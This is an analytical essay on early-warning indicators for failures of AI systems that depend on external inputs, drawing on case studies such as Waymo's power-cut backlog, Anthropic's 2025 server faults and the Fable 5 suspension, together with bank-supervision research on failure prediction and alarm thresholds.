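Many hospitals use models that read patients' records and alert staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When COVID-19 patients began to arrive in spring 2020, the number of alerts rose, and one hospital switched its model off. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the alerts before and during the pandemic.

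The input that changed was the mix of patients, which nobody controlled. COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and other signs of sepsis, so a model trained on earlier patients could easily confuse the two.

A raw count of alerts is a poor measure of this problem, because the number of patients changes too. Suppose a hospital normally has 400 patients and 40 alerts a day. In the pandemic it postpones planned operations, which leaves 260 patients, and the model gives 52 alerts a day. The count rises by 30%, but alerts per 100 patients double, from 10 to 20.

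The remaining patients are sicker and more of them may really have sepsis, so even the doubled rate doesn't show that the model has become worse. The hospital has to check how many alerts were right. If doctors confirmed sepsis in 12 of the 40 earlier alerts and 13 of the 52 later ones, false alerts rose from 7 to 15 per 100 patients. The alert rate is available the same day, while confirmation takes longer, so a hospital could use the alert rate to decide when to check the diagnoses.

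News from elsewhere gave earlier warning than any statistic from the hospital's own data. Hospitals in other cities and countries filled with COVID-19 patients before many American ones did, and a hospital could have asked at that point how its model would handle such patients.

Switching the model off stopped both the false alerts and the correct ones. That is a reasonable fallback if staff can still recognise sepsis without help, but doing so may be harder than expected in a hospital that has reorganised its nursing rounds around the alerts.

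### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street. Waymo controlled neither the lights nor the power supply.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They sometimes send a confirmation request to human support staff, according to IoT Insider, a technology news site. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

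Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive, a news site on urban policy. Normal service resumed by Sunday evening.

A natural indicator for this kind of failure is the load ratio, the number of requests per hour divided by the number that staff can answer per hour. In an invented example, staff can answer 200 requests an hour and normally get 60, a ratio of 0.3. During a power cut they get 300 an hour, so the ratio is 1.5 and the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After half an hour, 50 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

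Delays begin before the ratio reaches 1, because requests arrive in bunches. For one person answering requests that arrive at random and take varying times to answer, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = average answer time × ratio / (1 − ratio)

The average wait is one answer time at a ratio of 0.5 and nine answer times at 0.9. In a large team, waits stay short until the ratio is closer to 1 and then climb steeply. An alarm set at 1 would therefore go off too late.

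A load ratio calculated from ordinary days would not have warned Waymo, because few traffic signals are out on those days, so the cars send few requests about them. A live ratio would have risen soon after the lights went out. That might have given Waymo some minutes to pull its cars off the road before the backlog built up, but not enough time to train more staff.

A stress test could have given months of warning. Suppose 500 cars each meet 12 dark traffic signals an hour during a large power cut and ask for confirmation at 5% of them. They would make 300 requests an hour, 1.5 times what the staff can answer. To run this test, Waymo would have needed only a plausible number of dark signals and the request rate from its own logs.

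Even this estimate would probably be too low, because the failure makes itself worse. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately may then have to free one car before they can help the next, so requests take longer and staff can answer fewer of them.

The procedure that failed was probably adequate at first. According to IoT Insider, Waymo said the power cut exposed limitations in processes it had designed during its early deployment. A larger fleet sends more requests during the same power cut, so the company should recalculate the stressed ratio whenever it adds cars.

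Waymo responded with a software update to let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the example, halving the request rate to 2.5% would lower the stressed ratio to 0.75 without adding staff. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, so the company has to show that the cars are usually right without them.

### Anthropic's quality faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three server faults that made some replies from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

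| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault begins, affecting about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model |
| Early August | Users begin to report worse replies |
| 25 and 26 August | New software introduces the other two faults |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads requests over its servers worsens the routing fault; complaints spike |
| 31 August | The routing fault reaches its peak, at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
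| 2 to 12 September | Anthropic reverses the faulty changes and begins to roll out the routing fix |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its full account |

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. One developer, writing on the blog I Like Kill Nerds (2025), described "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in the weeks before the company confirmed a problem. The complaints were a lagging signal of the first fault, which had already started, but they preceded the worst hour by more than three weeks.

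Anthropic gives several reasons why the faults took so long to diagnose. Its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints spiked on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

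A small fault can reach many users. Anthropic found that about 30% of the people who used its programming tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad replies while others got none. Those who got none had reason to doubt the complaints.

A customer could have detected the later stage of the routing fault but probably not the earlier one. Suppose a software company asks Claude for 300 code changes a day, and 10% normally fail its tests. Suppose also that half the changes from misrouted requests fail. In the earlier stage, with 0.8% of requests misrouted, the company would expect 31 failures a day instead of 30. In the later stage, with 16% misrouted, it would expect 49, a count that would almost never occur by chance if the true failure rate were still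 10%.

The company could also have compared suppliers. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers the same models, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about one-ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service. Running the same tests through both services would have given the company a good clue that the servers, not its own prompts, were the cause, and it could then have sent its requests through Bedrock instead.

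Anthropic says it could not distinguish the complaints of early August from the usual variation in feedback. Users also complain about declining quality when nothing has changed, and without a count of such periods, the false alarm rate of complaints is unknown. We therefore can't conclude that Anthropic should have treated the August complaints as an alarm. The company has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and it is also working on better tools for investigating user reports.

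### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers had no similar complaints to watch before they lost access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. That Friday, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Mythos 5, a related model with more restricted access.

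According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order did not require a general shutdown, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account of the dispute, but the time of the order and its effect on customers are clear enough.

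The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access to Fable 5 the next day, after a 19-day interruption. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), Fable 5 would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. Customers who had tested the model in its first week therefore needed to test it again.

Customers could measure little that would have predicted the date of the order. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier kept a model of this class from the public because of its hacking abilities. That was a general sign of risk, but it was equally visible every day before the order, so it could show only that this model was more exposed to government action than most.

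Past outages would have been a poor guide to the length of this suspension. In the status records described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic each resolved more than 90% of incidents within ten hours. A firm that had planned for ten hours without its model would have covered about 2% of this suspension. Legal orders need a separate estimate from technical faults because their length depends on when an official decides to lift them, not on how quickly engineers can make repairs.

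The order left Anthropic's other models available, so customers had alternatives. Fable 5 was also so new that any firm using it had been working with something else, or without AI, the week before. A firm that had kept its old configuration could have switched back within minutes. A suspension a year after launch would probably have done much more damage, because by then firms would have adapted their prompts and software to Fable 5 and might have discarded what they used before.

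### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor, a popular AI programming tool, was warned well in advance that it would lose access to OpenAI's models, but the loss never happened. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the models and proposed 12 November as the last day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) said that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had violated contracts. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

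The notice period was 76 days, the maximum under the contract. OpenAI gave GPT-5 users six months' notice before the model's scheduled retirement in December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

Some signs appeared earlier. In late April, more than six months before the proposed cutoff, SpaceX and Cursor tentatively agreed to merge, as Fortune (2026) reported. Past disputes between Musk's companies and OpenAI were also public. Cursor could have concluded from these facts and the cancellation clause in its contract that its supply was at risk. Developers who used Cursor could have known about the planned merger and the disputes, but may not have known about the clause.

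On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access instead of ending it, and set no new end date. On 2 December, it announced an agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and adds newer ones, including Astra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. According to the French technology site Clubic, OpenAI said the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX uses its models, but did not explain why it reversed its decision.

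Even a completed cutoff would not have stopped most people's work. They could have switched to another company's model inside Cursor, or bought access from OpenAI directly and used their own account key in Cursor. However, several of Cursor's most convenient features need models that Cursor itself supplies, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*. Cursor said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of its user traffic, which suggests a limited loss but doesn't show how well other models would have handled those requests.

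The law offered little protection when a provider cut off supply, because European rules on switching between cloud services only help customers who choose to leave, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

It is hard to say whether the August notice was a correct warning. Access did not end on 12 November or in the three weeks after, so a strict scorer would call it a false alarm. But the notice may have pushed the companies to negotiate and so helped prevent the loss of access. Any indicator that people act on has this problem, because a warning looks wrong afterwards if the remedy works.

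After OpenAI said in August that it would not provide future models to Cursor, users who prepared for November spent time on a move that proved unnecessary. Some of that work may still be useful, since a tested second model also protects against an ordinary outage.

### The cases compared

In the table below, lead time runs from the first usable signal to the worst point of the failure, or to the planned cutoff in Cursor's case.

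| Case | Input and who controlled it | Measurable beforehand | Lead time | Who acted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Searches (the public) and the search engine (Google) | Estimates that stayed above the official figures | Probably weeks, since the error persisted | Researchers, who explained the error afterwards | Estimates more than double the official figure; bad publicity |
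| Sepsis alerts | The mix of patients (nobody) | Outbreaks elsewhere; alerts per patient | Possibly weeks from outbreaks elsewhere; little from alerts | One hospital, which switched its model off | More alerts for staff; no alerts at that hospital |
| Waymo | Traffic lights and power (outside parties); human replies (Waymo) | Requests relative to staff capacity | Months from a stress test; minutes from live data | Waymo, which withdrew its cars | Blocked streets; interrupted service until Sunday evening |
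| Claude quality faults | Servers for hosted models (Anthropic) | Users' complaints; customers' own test results | More than three weeks before the peak | Anthropic, which fixed the faults | Worse replies for some users |
| Claude Fable 5 | Access to a hosted model (the US government and Anthropic) | General signs of legal risk, but no date | None | Anthropic, which disabled the model; the government, which lifted the order | 19 days without the model |
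| Cursor | Access to hosted models (OpenAI) | The merger, the cancellation clause and the notice | Over six months from the merger news; 76 days from the notice | OpenAI, which extended access and then reversed its decision | No cutoff; time spent on preparations |

On its own, the table makes early warning look easier than it is, because people wrote about these cases after something had gone wrong or nearly had. Boettiger and Hastings found the same bias in studies of sudden collapses. The complaints about Claude in early August look significant now because Anthropic later confirmed the faults. There would be no case report about similar complaints in a month without a fault.

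Suppose 1,000 companies build products on hosted models, and 100 of them change owners in a given year. Three of those 100 lose access to a model, as do nine of the other 900. A change of ownership is a useful indicator because it triples the risk, from 1% to 3%. But if every change of ownership were treated as a warning, 97 of the 100 warnings would be false alarms, and nine of the twelve losses would come without one. A collection of case reports might include all three companies that changed owners and lost a model, but none of the 97 that changed owners and kept theirs.

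The available cases are also unrepresentative, because they involve large companies or public services, whose failures attract journalists and researchers. A small firm whose price feed gives wrong prices for a month has little reason to publish an account of it, so case reports can't show which kinds of input fail most often.

An operator can avoid some of this bias by keeping its own records. It has to write down each indicator and its alarm level in advance, log every warning, and record after a fixed period whether a failure followed and whether anyone had acted to prevent it. The records also need to include quiet periods, and a single operator may wait years for enough failures to compare with them. Bank supervisors have a large advantage because they can study the signs that preceded the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and then check how many banks with the same signs survived.

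## Bank supervision: the record of its early warnings and what transfers to AI

Researchers have checked banks' early-warning ratios against thousands of failures and many more banks that survived. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems. Banks are still a useful comparison because they depend on money that other people can withdraw, much as an AI system depends on external inputs.

### Funding that can leave

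A bank makes loans that last for years with money that depositors can often withdraw at once, but much of this money stays put. A household with $3,000 in its account has little reason to move it when the bank makes a loss, because US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000. Noncore funding comes from price-sensitive lenders and depositors, who are likely to leave when conditions worsen. It includes loans from other financial firms, large fixed-term deposits, and brokered deposits, which an intermediary places with banks for its clients.

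US supervisors have measured reliance on this money with the net noncore funding dependence ratio. FFIEC's *Liquidity & Funding* (2025), part of a guide published by a council of US bank supervisors, gives the formula:

net noncore funding dependence = (noncore liabilities − short-term investments) / long-term assets

Noncore liabilities are fixed-term deposits of more than $250,000, insured brokered deposits, deposits in foreign offices and several kinds of borrowing. Short-term investments include interest-bearing balances at other banks and debt securities that mature within a year. Long-term assets are mainly loans and longer-dated securities.

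Suppose a bank has 200 million dollars of noncore liabilities, 50 million of short-term investments and 750 million of long-term assets. Its ratio is (200 − 50)/750, or 20%. If all its noncore funders withdrew their money, the bank could repay 50 million from its short-term investments, but it would have to find new funding for the other 150 million or sell long-term assets, perhaps at a loss.

The ratio does not show how long the bank could hold out. The liquidity coverage ratio, which international regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, does include time:

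liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets / expected net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The international standard requires a ratio of at least 100%. A bank with 120 million dollars of liquid assets that expects 150 million to flow out and 50 million to come in has a net outflow of 100 million and a ratio of 120%. Like the cover ratio for AI inputs, this compares what a firm has in reserve with what it expects to need. The result depends on assumptions about how many depositors will leave. If the net outflow were 160 million instead, spread evenly over the month, the bank would run out of liquid assets after about 22 days.

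The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, built an early-warning system called Canary around benchmarks for this kind of ratio. The benchmarks covered credit, interest-rate and liquidity risk, and helped examiners decide which banks to look at first. They are not legal limits, and a bank can exceed one for a harmless reason, though a harmless explanation is less likely when a bank exceeds several at once.

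### The record since 1863

The best evidence that such ratios work comes from *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner 2025), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2026. The paper uses the accounts of about 37,000 US banks, more than 5,000 of which failed. The data cover national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. Most of the analysis of the earlier banks stops around 1934, when federal deposit insurance began.

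The models use a few numbers from published accounts. Solvency, meaning whether a bank's assets are worth more than its debts, is hard to observe directly, so the models use proxies. These are income as a share of assets for the modern period and the share of a bank's equity that came from retained profits for the earlier period. The models also measure noncore funding more simply than the official ratio does, so the results support the general idea behind the ratio rather than its exact formula.

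For failures within the next year, the full model has an AUC of 86% in the period before deposit insurance, and the modern models that include solvency reach about 95%. These figures come from testing the models on the same data used to fit them. The table gives results from a harder test, in which each prediction uses only data from earlier years.

| Measures in the model | AUC, 1863–1934 | AUC, 1959–2024 |
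|---|---|---|
| Solvency | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| Noncore funding | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Solvency and noncore funding | 84.6% | 94.6% |
| Both, plus growth of the bank and the economy | 85.1% | 94.5% |

In the modern period, adding noncore funding to solvency hardly changes the AUC, but the benefit is clearer among the banks that look most dangerous. If a supervisor set the alarm threshold so high that it caught only one failure in ten, 2.7% of the modern warnings would be right using noncore funding alone, 37% using solvency alone, and 47% using both. An indicator can therefore have an AUC of 79%, as noncore funding alone does, and still be nearly useless for deciding which few banks to investigate.

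In both periods, a bank in the worst 5% on both measures had a 27% chance of failing within three years. The average bank's chance was 2.5% in the earlier period and 1% in the modern one.

Even so, the probability of failure at a given rank changes over time, so a supervisor who relies on past rates can badly underestimate the risk. Liberty Street Economics' *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024), which describes an earlier draft that used slightly different measures, divides the early years into shorter periods. Banks in the worst 5% on both measures had a three-year failure risk of about 14% between 1865 and 1904, but 42% during the Great Depression.

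### Is noncore funding a cause or a symptom?

In the decade before a modern bank failed, noncore funding typically rose by 18 percentage points as a share of its assets. Correia and colleagues mostly interpret this rise as a sign of existing losses, rather than as evidence that unreliable funders caused the failure. A bank that is losing money may have to borrow from expensive sources to cover its losses.

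Causation can also run the other way. Expensive funding reduces profits, and funders who withdraw quickly can cause a weak bank to fail. Some banks use noncore funding to grow fast and make bad loans, so the funding rises before the losses appear. Correia and colleagues take no position on cause and effect in their prediction models. They conclude from their other evidence that the primary cause of failure is almost always deterioration in the bank's own condition.

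Part of that evidence comes from the years before deposit insurance, when a panic could most easily have destroyed a healthy bank. Runs were common, and failing banks lost an average of 14% of their deposits between their last published accounts and closure. But government examiners named runs or a loss of public confidence as the cause of fewer than 2% of the failures they classified. The officials who liquidated the failed banks recovered an average of only 52% of the assets' book value, which suggests that most of these banks were already insolvent.

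The closure itself could have caused some of the missing 48%. Runs on solvent banks could explain less than 8% of failures if closure destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed somewhat more than 20% of a bank's value. Noncore funding therefore usually accompanies weakening solvency and may speed up failure, but it is seldom the initial cause.

Before 1934, however, noncore funding predicted failure better than the solvency measure did. Funding pressure may have mattered more without deposit insurance. Accounting rules were also looser, so a bank could hide its losses more easily than its borrowing.

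### A hypothesis for AI systems

If AI systems resemble banks, reliance on external inputs will predict failure well only when combined with poor internal quality. For an AI system, poor quality could mean few tests, an untried fallback, or a high error rate even when every input works. A firm with these problems might also buy more external inputs because it lacks the staff to build its own, just as a weak bank borrows more.

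Researchers could test this by measuring both properties in many systems and counting failures over the following year. Suppose they follow 1,000 systems, 250 in each group, and get these hypothetical results.

| | Good internal quality | Poor internal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliance | 2 failures (0.8%) | 3 failures (1.2%) |
| High reliance | 3 failures (1.2%) | 12 failures (4.8%) |

Anyone who looked only at reliance would assign a 3% risk to all 500 high-reliance systems, but the poorly built half would fail at four times the rate of the well-built half. If both halves failed at 3%, the hypothesis would be wrong, and reliance alone would be a sufficient warning.

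The banking result probably will not carry over unchanged. A bank's funders leave because they fear for that bank, but the provider of a hosted model does not usually withdraw it over one customer's bad software. When Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, well-run and badly run customers lost access at the same time.

Internal quality can still affect whether a customer fails after a supplier withdraws a service. Suppose 10% of suppliers withdraw a service in a given year. If well-run customers fail in one withdrawal out of ten and badly run customers in eight out of ten, their annual risks from this cause are 1% and 8%. A customer that doesn't use the service has no risk from its withdrawal, however badly run it is. The combination of reliance and poor quality would then be dangerous, as in banking, but for a different reason.

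### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's failure after a run in March 2023 surprised many people, but its supervisors had already seen problems there. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how supervisors respond to problems they find. The report covers Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in the same month. The two failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $3.2 billion.

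Supervisors had identified many concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions that would have forced the banks to fix them. In July 2022, the Federal Reserve began an informal action against Silicon Valley Bank (informal actions include agreements to make specific changes), but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

GAO found that the Federal Reserve had guidance but no enforceable rules on how banks must manage risk, and thinks this may have contributed to the delay. Federal Reserve officials said they didn't need such rules because examiners could address poor management through written demands, and the law already allowed action against any unsafe practice. GAO points out that the OCC has the same legal power and still wrote enforceable standards for large banks. OCC examiners said these standards made it easier to escalate concerns.

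GAO describes how the OCC dealt with one small bank. An annual examination found that the bank's risks were growing. About three months later, the OCC began a closer examination of the bank's financial technology business, which led to an informal enforcement action. The next annual report found that the bank had not kept to its plan and was still expanding the business, so the OCC moved to formal action. GAO chose the banks in its sample deliberately, so the case shows how escalation can work but not how often it prevents a failure.

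The early concerns about Silicon Valley Bank were also weaker warnings than they seem in hindsight. The OCC alone issued 6,775 supervisory concerns between January 2018 and May 2023, or about seven for each of the roughly 940 institutions it supervised in 2024. Very few of those institutions failed. A supervisor needs to know which concerns are serious, and counting open concerns is a poor way to find out.

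The noncore ratio would also have missed much of the risk. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to run. But the official definition of core deposits includes all checking and savings accounts, whatever their size, so ten million dollars in a company's checking account counts as stable even though the company can move it in an afternoon. FFIEC's *Liquidity & Funding* (2026) includes a separate ratio for uninsured deposits, but not all banks report the figure needed to calculate it.

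An AI operator can make the same mistake if it classifies inputs by their form. A paid data feed whose contract allows cancellation at a week's notice may be a greater risk than a free public website that has not changed in ten years, even though the contract makes the feed look more stable.

### How long people wait before acting

Depositors were slow to act on warnings even when their own money was at stake. Before deposit insurance, they lost an average of 34% of their money when a bank failed. Yet in the more detailed models in *Failing Banks*, more than 48% of failing banks had a predicted three-year failure risk above 20% in the year before they failed. Those predictions used only public figures, although depositors at the time did not have the models.

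Modern supervisors' ratings of banks seem to respond to trouble more than they anticipate it. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) compared how well these confidential ratings and simple financial measures predict bank failures. The ratings did slightly better for failures within a year, with an AUC of 96.0% against 93.6%, but the financial measures did much better for failures four to five years away, at 77.8% against 65.6%.

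The same study provides evidence that acting sooner reduces losses. In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns supervising some banks, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. Which examiner a bank had at the start of the 2008 crisis was close to random, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Among banks that failed, stricter supervision led to closure about 430 days sooner and reduced the cost to the insurance fund by about 9% of the bank's assets. The cost estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 116 failures.

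Stricter supervision also raised the chance that a bank would fail by 3.2 percentage points, presumably because supervisors closed banks that would otherwise have survived or lasted longer. Lending grew about six percentage points less between 2008 and 2013.

Delay also makes indicators look more accurate than they would if people acted on them promptly. If supervisors let a weak bank stay open for two more years, its accounts have time to get worse, and its eventual failure becomes easier to predict. Correia and colleagues list this as one possible reason for the high AUC in modern data.

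### Tying a level to an action

Deciding in advance what each reading will trigger can shorten the delay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates indicators of reactor performance, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, on a scale from green through white and yellow to red. A published table shows the operator and the regulator in advance how the response escalates as results get worse, from routine inspection through extra inspections to an order that can close the plant.

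US banking law has a similar rule for capital, a bank's cushion against losses. Since 1991, a bank whose capital has almost run out must raise more within 90 days or close. But capital often falls only after other signs of trouble have appeared, so GAO has recommended that Congress consider triggers based on those earlier signs, such as poor management or heavy exposure to interest rates.

An AI operator could set bands for the cover ratio of each critical input. The levels and deadlines below are invented.

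| Band | Cover ratio | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 or more | Recalculate every three months |
| White | 1 to 2 | Choose a replacement within 30 days |
| Yellow | 0.5 to 1 | Test the replacement on real cases within 14 days |
| Red | Below 0.5 | Move critical work to a fallback until the ratio improves |

Deadlines for acting on a warning have to fit within the warning time. GAO found that the Federal Reserve took about ten months after downgrading one large institution to issue an informal enforcement action. If a firm took that long to replace a model whose shutdown was announced 92 days in advance, it would go more than six months without a replacement.

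Fixed responses can be wrong in a particular case. A red result might come from a typing error, and moving claims to manual processing could do more harm than waiting a day to check. The firm can let a named manager suspend the response, as long as the manager records the reason and a review date. If the firm then does nothing, it is because someone decided to, which was not clearly the case at Silicon Valley Bank.

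### Choosing the alarm level

Suppose 1,000 AI systems are in use and 20 will fail this year. An indicator catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the sound systems. It gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its 114 warnings are right.

This indicator classifies 898 of the 1,000 systems correctly, while a rule that never gives a warning classifies 980 correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge it. *Bank Networks from Text* (2014), which includes an early-warning model for banks, describes this problem and a way around it. The supervisor gives missed crises a weight μ, between 0 and 1, and false alarms a weight of 1 − μ, then looks for the alarm level with the lowest total loss.

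In practice, it may be easier to ask how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed failure. Suppose a stricter setting of the same indicator catches 50% of failures and flags 2% of sound systems. It would give 10 correct warnings and about 20 false ones.

| Setting | Missed failures | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 false alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 50 false alarms |
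|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 20 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 10 | 20 | 120 | 520 |
| Loose | 4 | 98 | 138 | 298 |

The loose setting catches six more failures but raises 78 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed failure costs more than 13 times as much as a false alarm. A missed failure probably costs less than that in a system that drafts marketing emails, but in one that approves insurance claims, a week of wrong payments could easily cost 50 times as much as an engineer's day of checking.

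Real bank data show the same trade-off. The next table applies the hit and false alarm rates that *Failing Banks* reports for its full modern model to 10,000 banks, of which 34 fail within a year. The model gives each bank a probability of failure, and the supervisor investigates every bank whose probability is above the alarm level.

| Alarm level | Failures caught, out of 34 | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
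|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 1,435 | 2% |
| 2% | 30 | 548 | 5% |
| 5% | 25 | 149 | 14% |
| 10% | 17 | 40 | 30% |

Raising the warning threshold from 1% to 2% avoids nearly 900 false alarms and misses only about two more failures. Raising it from 5% to 10% avoids about 110 false alarms and misses eight more failures. Even one of the best-tested early-warning models is usually wrong when it gives a warning, because failures are so rare.

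A low share of correct warnings matters less if the warnings are easy to check. In the AI example, the operator could run an input-removal test on the 114 flagged systems. If the test confirmed 90% of the real problems and cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 14 correct warnings and 10 false ones would remain, so 59% would be correct. This assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the indicator's. If neither detects silent changes, for example, passing both gives little reassurance.

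### Does the banking record transfer?

Banking ratios work under conditions that AI systems only partly meet. One condition is that banks all calculate the ratios in the same way. The official guide traces each ratio to numbered lines in a standard report, so two analysts with the same accounts get the same answer. A reliance ratio for an AI system, by contrast, depends on which test cases the operator picks, how it scores them and what it counts as external.

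Even official definitions change. Until March 2010, the noncore ratio counted fixed-term deposits of 100,000 dollars or more, and since then it has counted only those above 250,000. If half of the 200 million dollars in the earlier example had been ordinary deposits of 150,000 dollars each, the new definition would have cut the bank's ratio from 20% to 6.7%. A trend line across that date would have shown a much safer bank, even though its deposits had not changed.

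But the definitions don't have to be perfect. Correia and colleagues had to use different measures for different periods, because the old accounts lacked much of the detail, and their models still predicted failures well. A group of AI operators could probably learn something useful from a rough measure, as long as they all calculated it the same way and kept the old series when they changed it.

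US banks have filed balance sheets every quarter since 1976, while the authorities in the Financial Stability Board's survey collected AI data once a year at most. Even quarterly reports would be too slow to catch a sudden change in a hosted model.

The shortage of recorded failures is a harder problem. The modern bank sample contains about 2,000 failures. If 2% of AI systems fail each year, collecting that many would require following 50,000 systems for two years. An indicator that caught 16 of only 20 failures would have a measured hit rate of 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

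Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. A bank failure has a date because an official closes the bank, but an AI system that gives worse answers for two months and then recovers may leave no record. A scheme like aviation's, in which operators confidentially report incidents to a central body, could supply more cases, but it would omit failures that operators never noticed.

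The evidence from mature banks may apply least well to young AI systems, where operators need it most. Correia and colleagues left out banks less than three years old because such banks may fail for different reasons. Many AI systems in use today are younger than that, or have changed so much that their first-year records describe a different product.

Banks also tend to deteriorate slowly. The share of bad loans at modern banks rose by about ten percentage points in the five years before they failed. Using only earlier data, the full model still had an AUC of 80.5% for predicting failure within five years. Some AI problems develop slowly too, as when an operator adds uses of the same hosted model every month without testing its fallback. Ratios can give good warning of these problems, but they cannot predict when a government will suspend a model or a supplier will change its units.

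An AI system's operator can intervene more easily than a bank supervisor can. It can change suppliers, restore an old version or switch the system off without first proving a violation. An outside regulator has less power, and in most sectors it cannot shut down an AI system just because a ratio looks bad. This suggests a division of work in which operators act on their own indicators, and regulators or industry bodies pool records of the failures that no operator can collect alone.

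### When a ratio becomes a target

A common objection to official indicators is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are rewarded for improving it. This can easily happen to the noncore ratio. Suppose a customer has a million dollars in a one-year deposit, which counts as noncore. If the bank persuades the customer to move the money to a savings account, it becomes core and the ratio improves, although the customer can now withdraw it much sooner.

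An AI operator could improve its numbers in similar ways. It could choose test cases that rarely need the web, classify a hosted model as internal because its own engineers wrote the prompts, or estimate that a replacement will take ten days without trying one.

The long banking record partly supports the use of ratios. Financial measures kept their predictive power in the modern period, when banks knew that supervisors were watching, and the model's AUC was 96.6% for 2007 to 2024. But the measures in that model were not the exact ratios that supervisors used as benchmarks, so banks had less reason to manipulate them.

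On-site inspections can correct some of the overly favourable figures that banks report. *Supervising Failing Banks* reports that banks were more likely to revise their accounts after an on-site examination, especially one by the stricter federal examiners. In banks that later failed, these revisions added up to a substantial amount. An inspector of an AI system could choose the test cases, switch off an input without notice and time how long it takes to replace it.

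Using several measures also makes manipulation harder. The bank that moved its customer's money into a savings account would lower its noncore ratio, but its uninsured deposits would stay the same. If an operator chose easy test cases to lower its reliance ratio, its real error rate would still jump during the next outage.

If a bad ratio leads to a fine, managers have a strong incentive to make the number look good, whereas they have less to gain from hiding the problem if it leads to a test and help finding a second supplier. The indicator should also encourage some ways of improving the number. For example, a firm that raises its cover ratio by running real claims through a second supplier has made itself safer, even if it did so only for the score.
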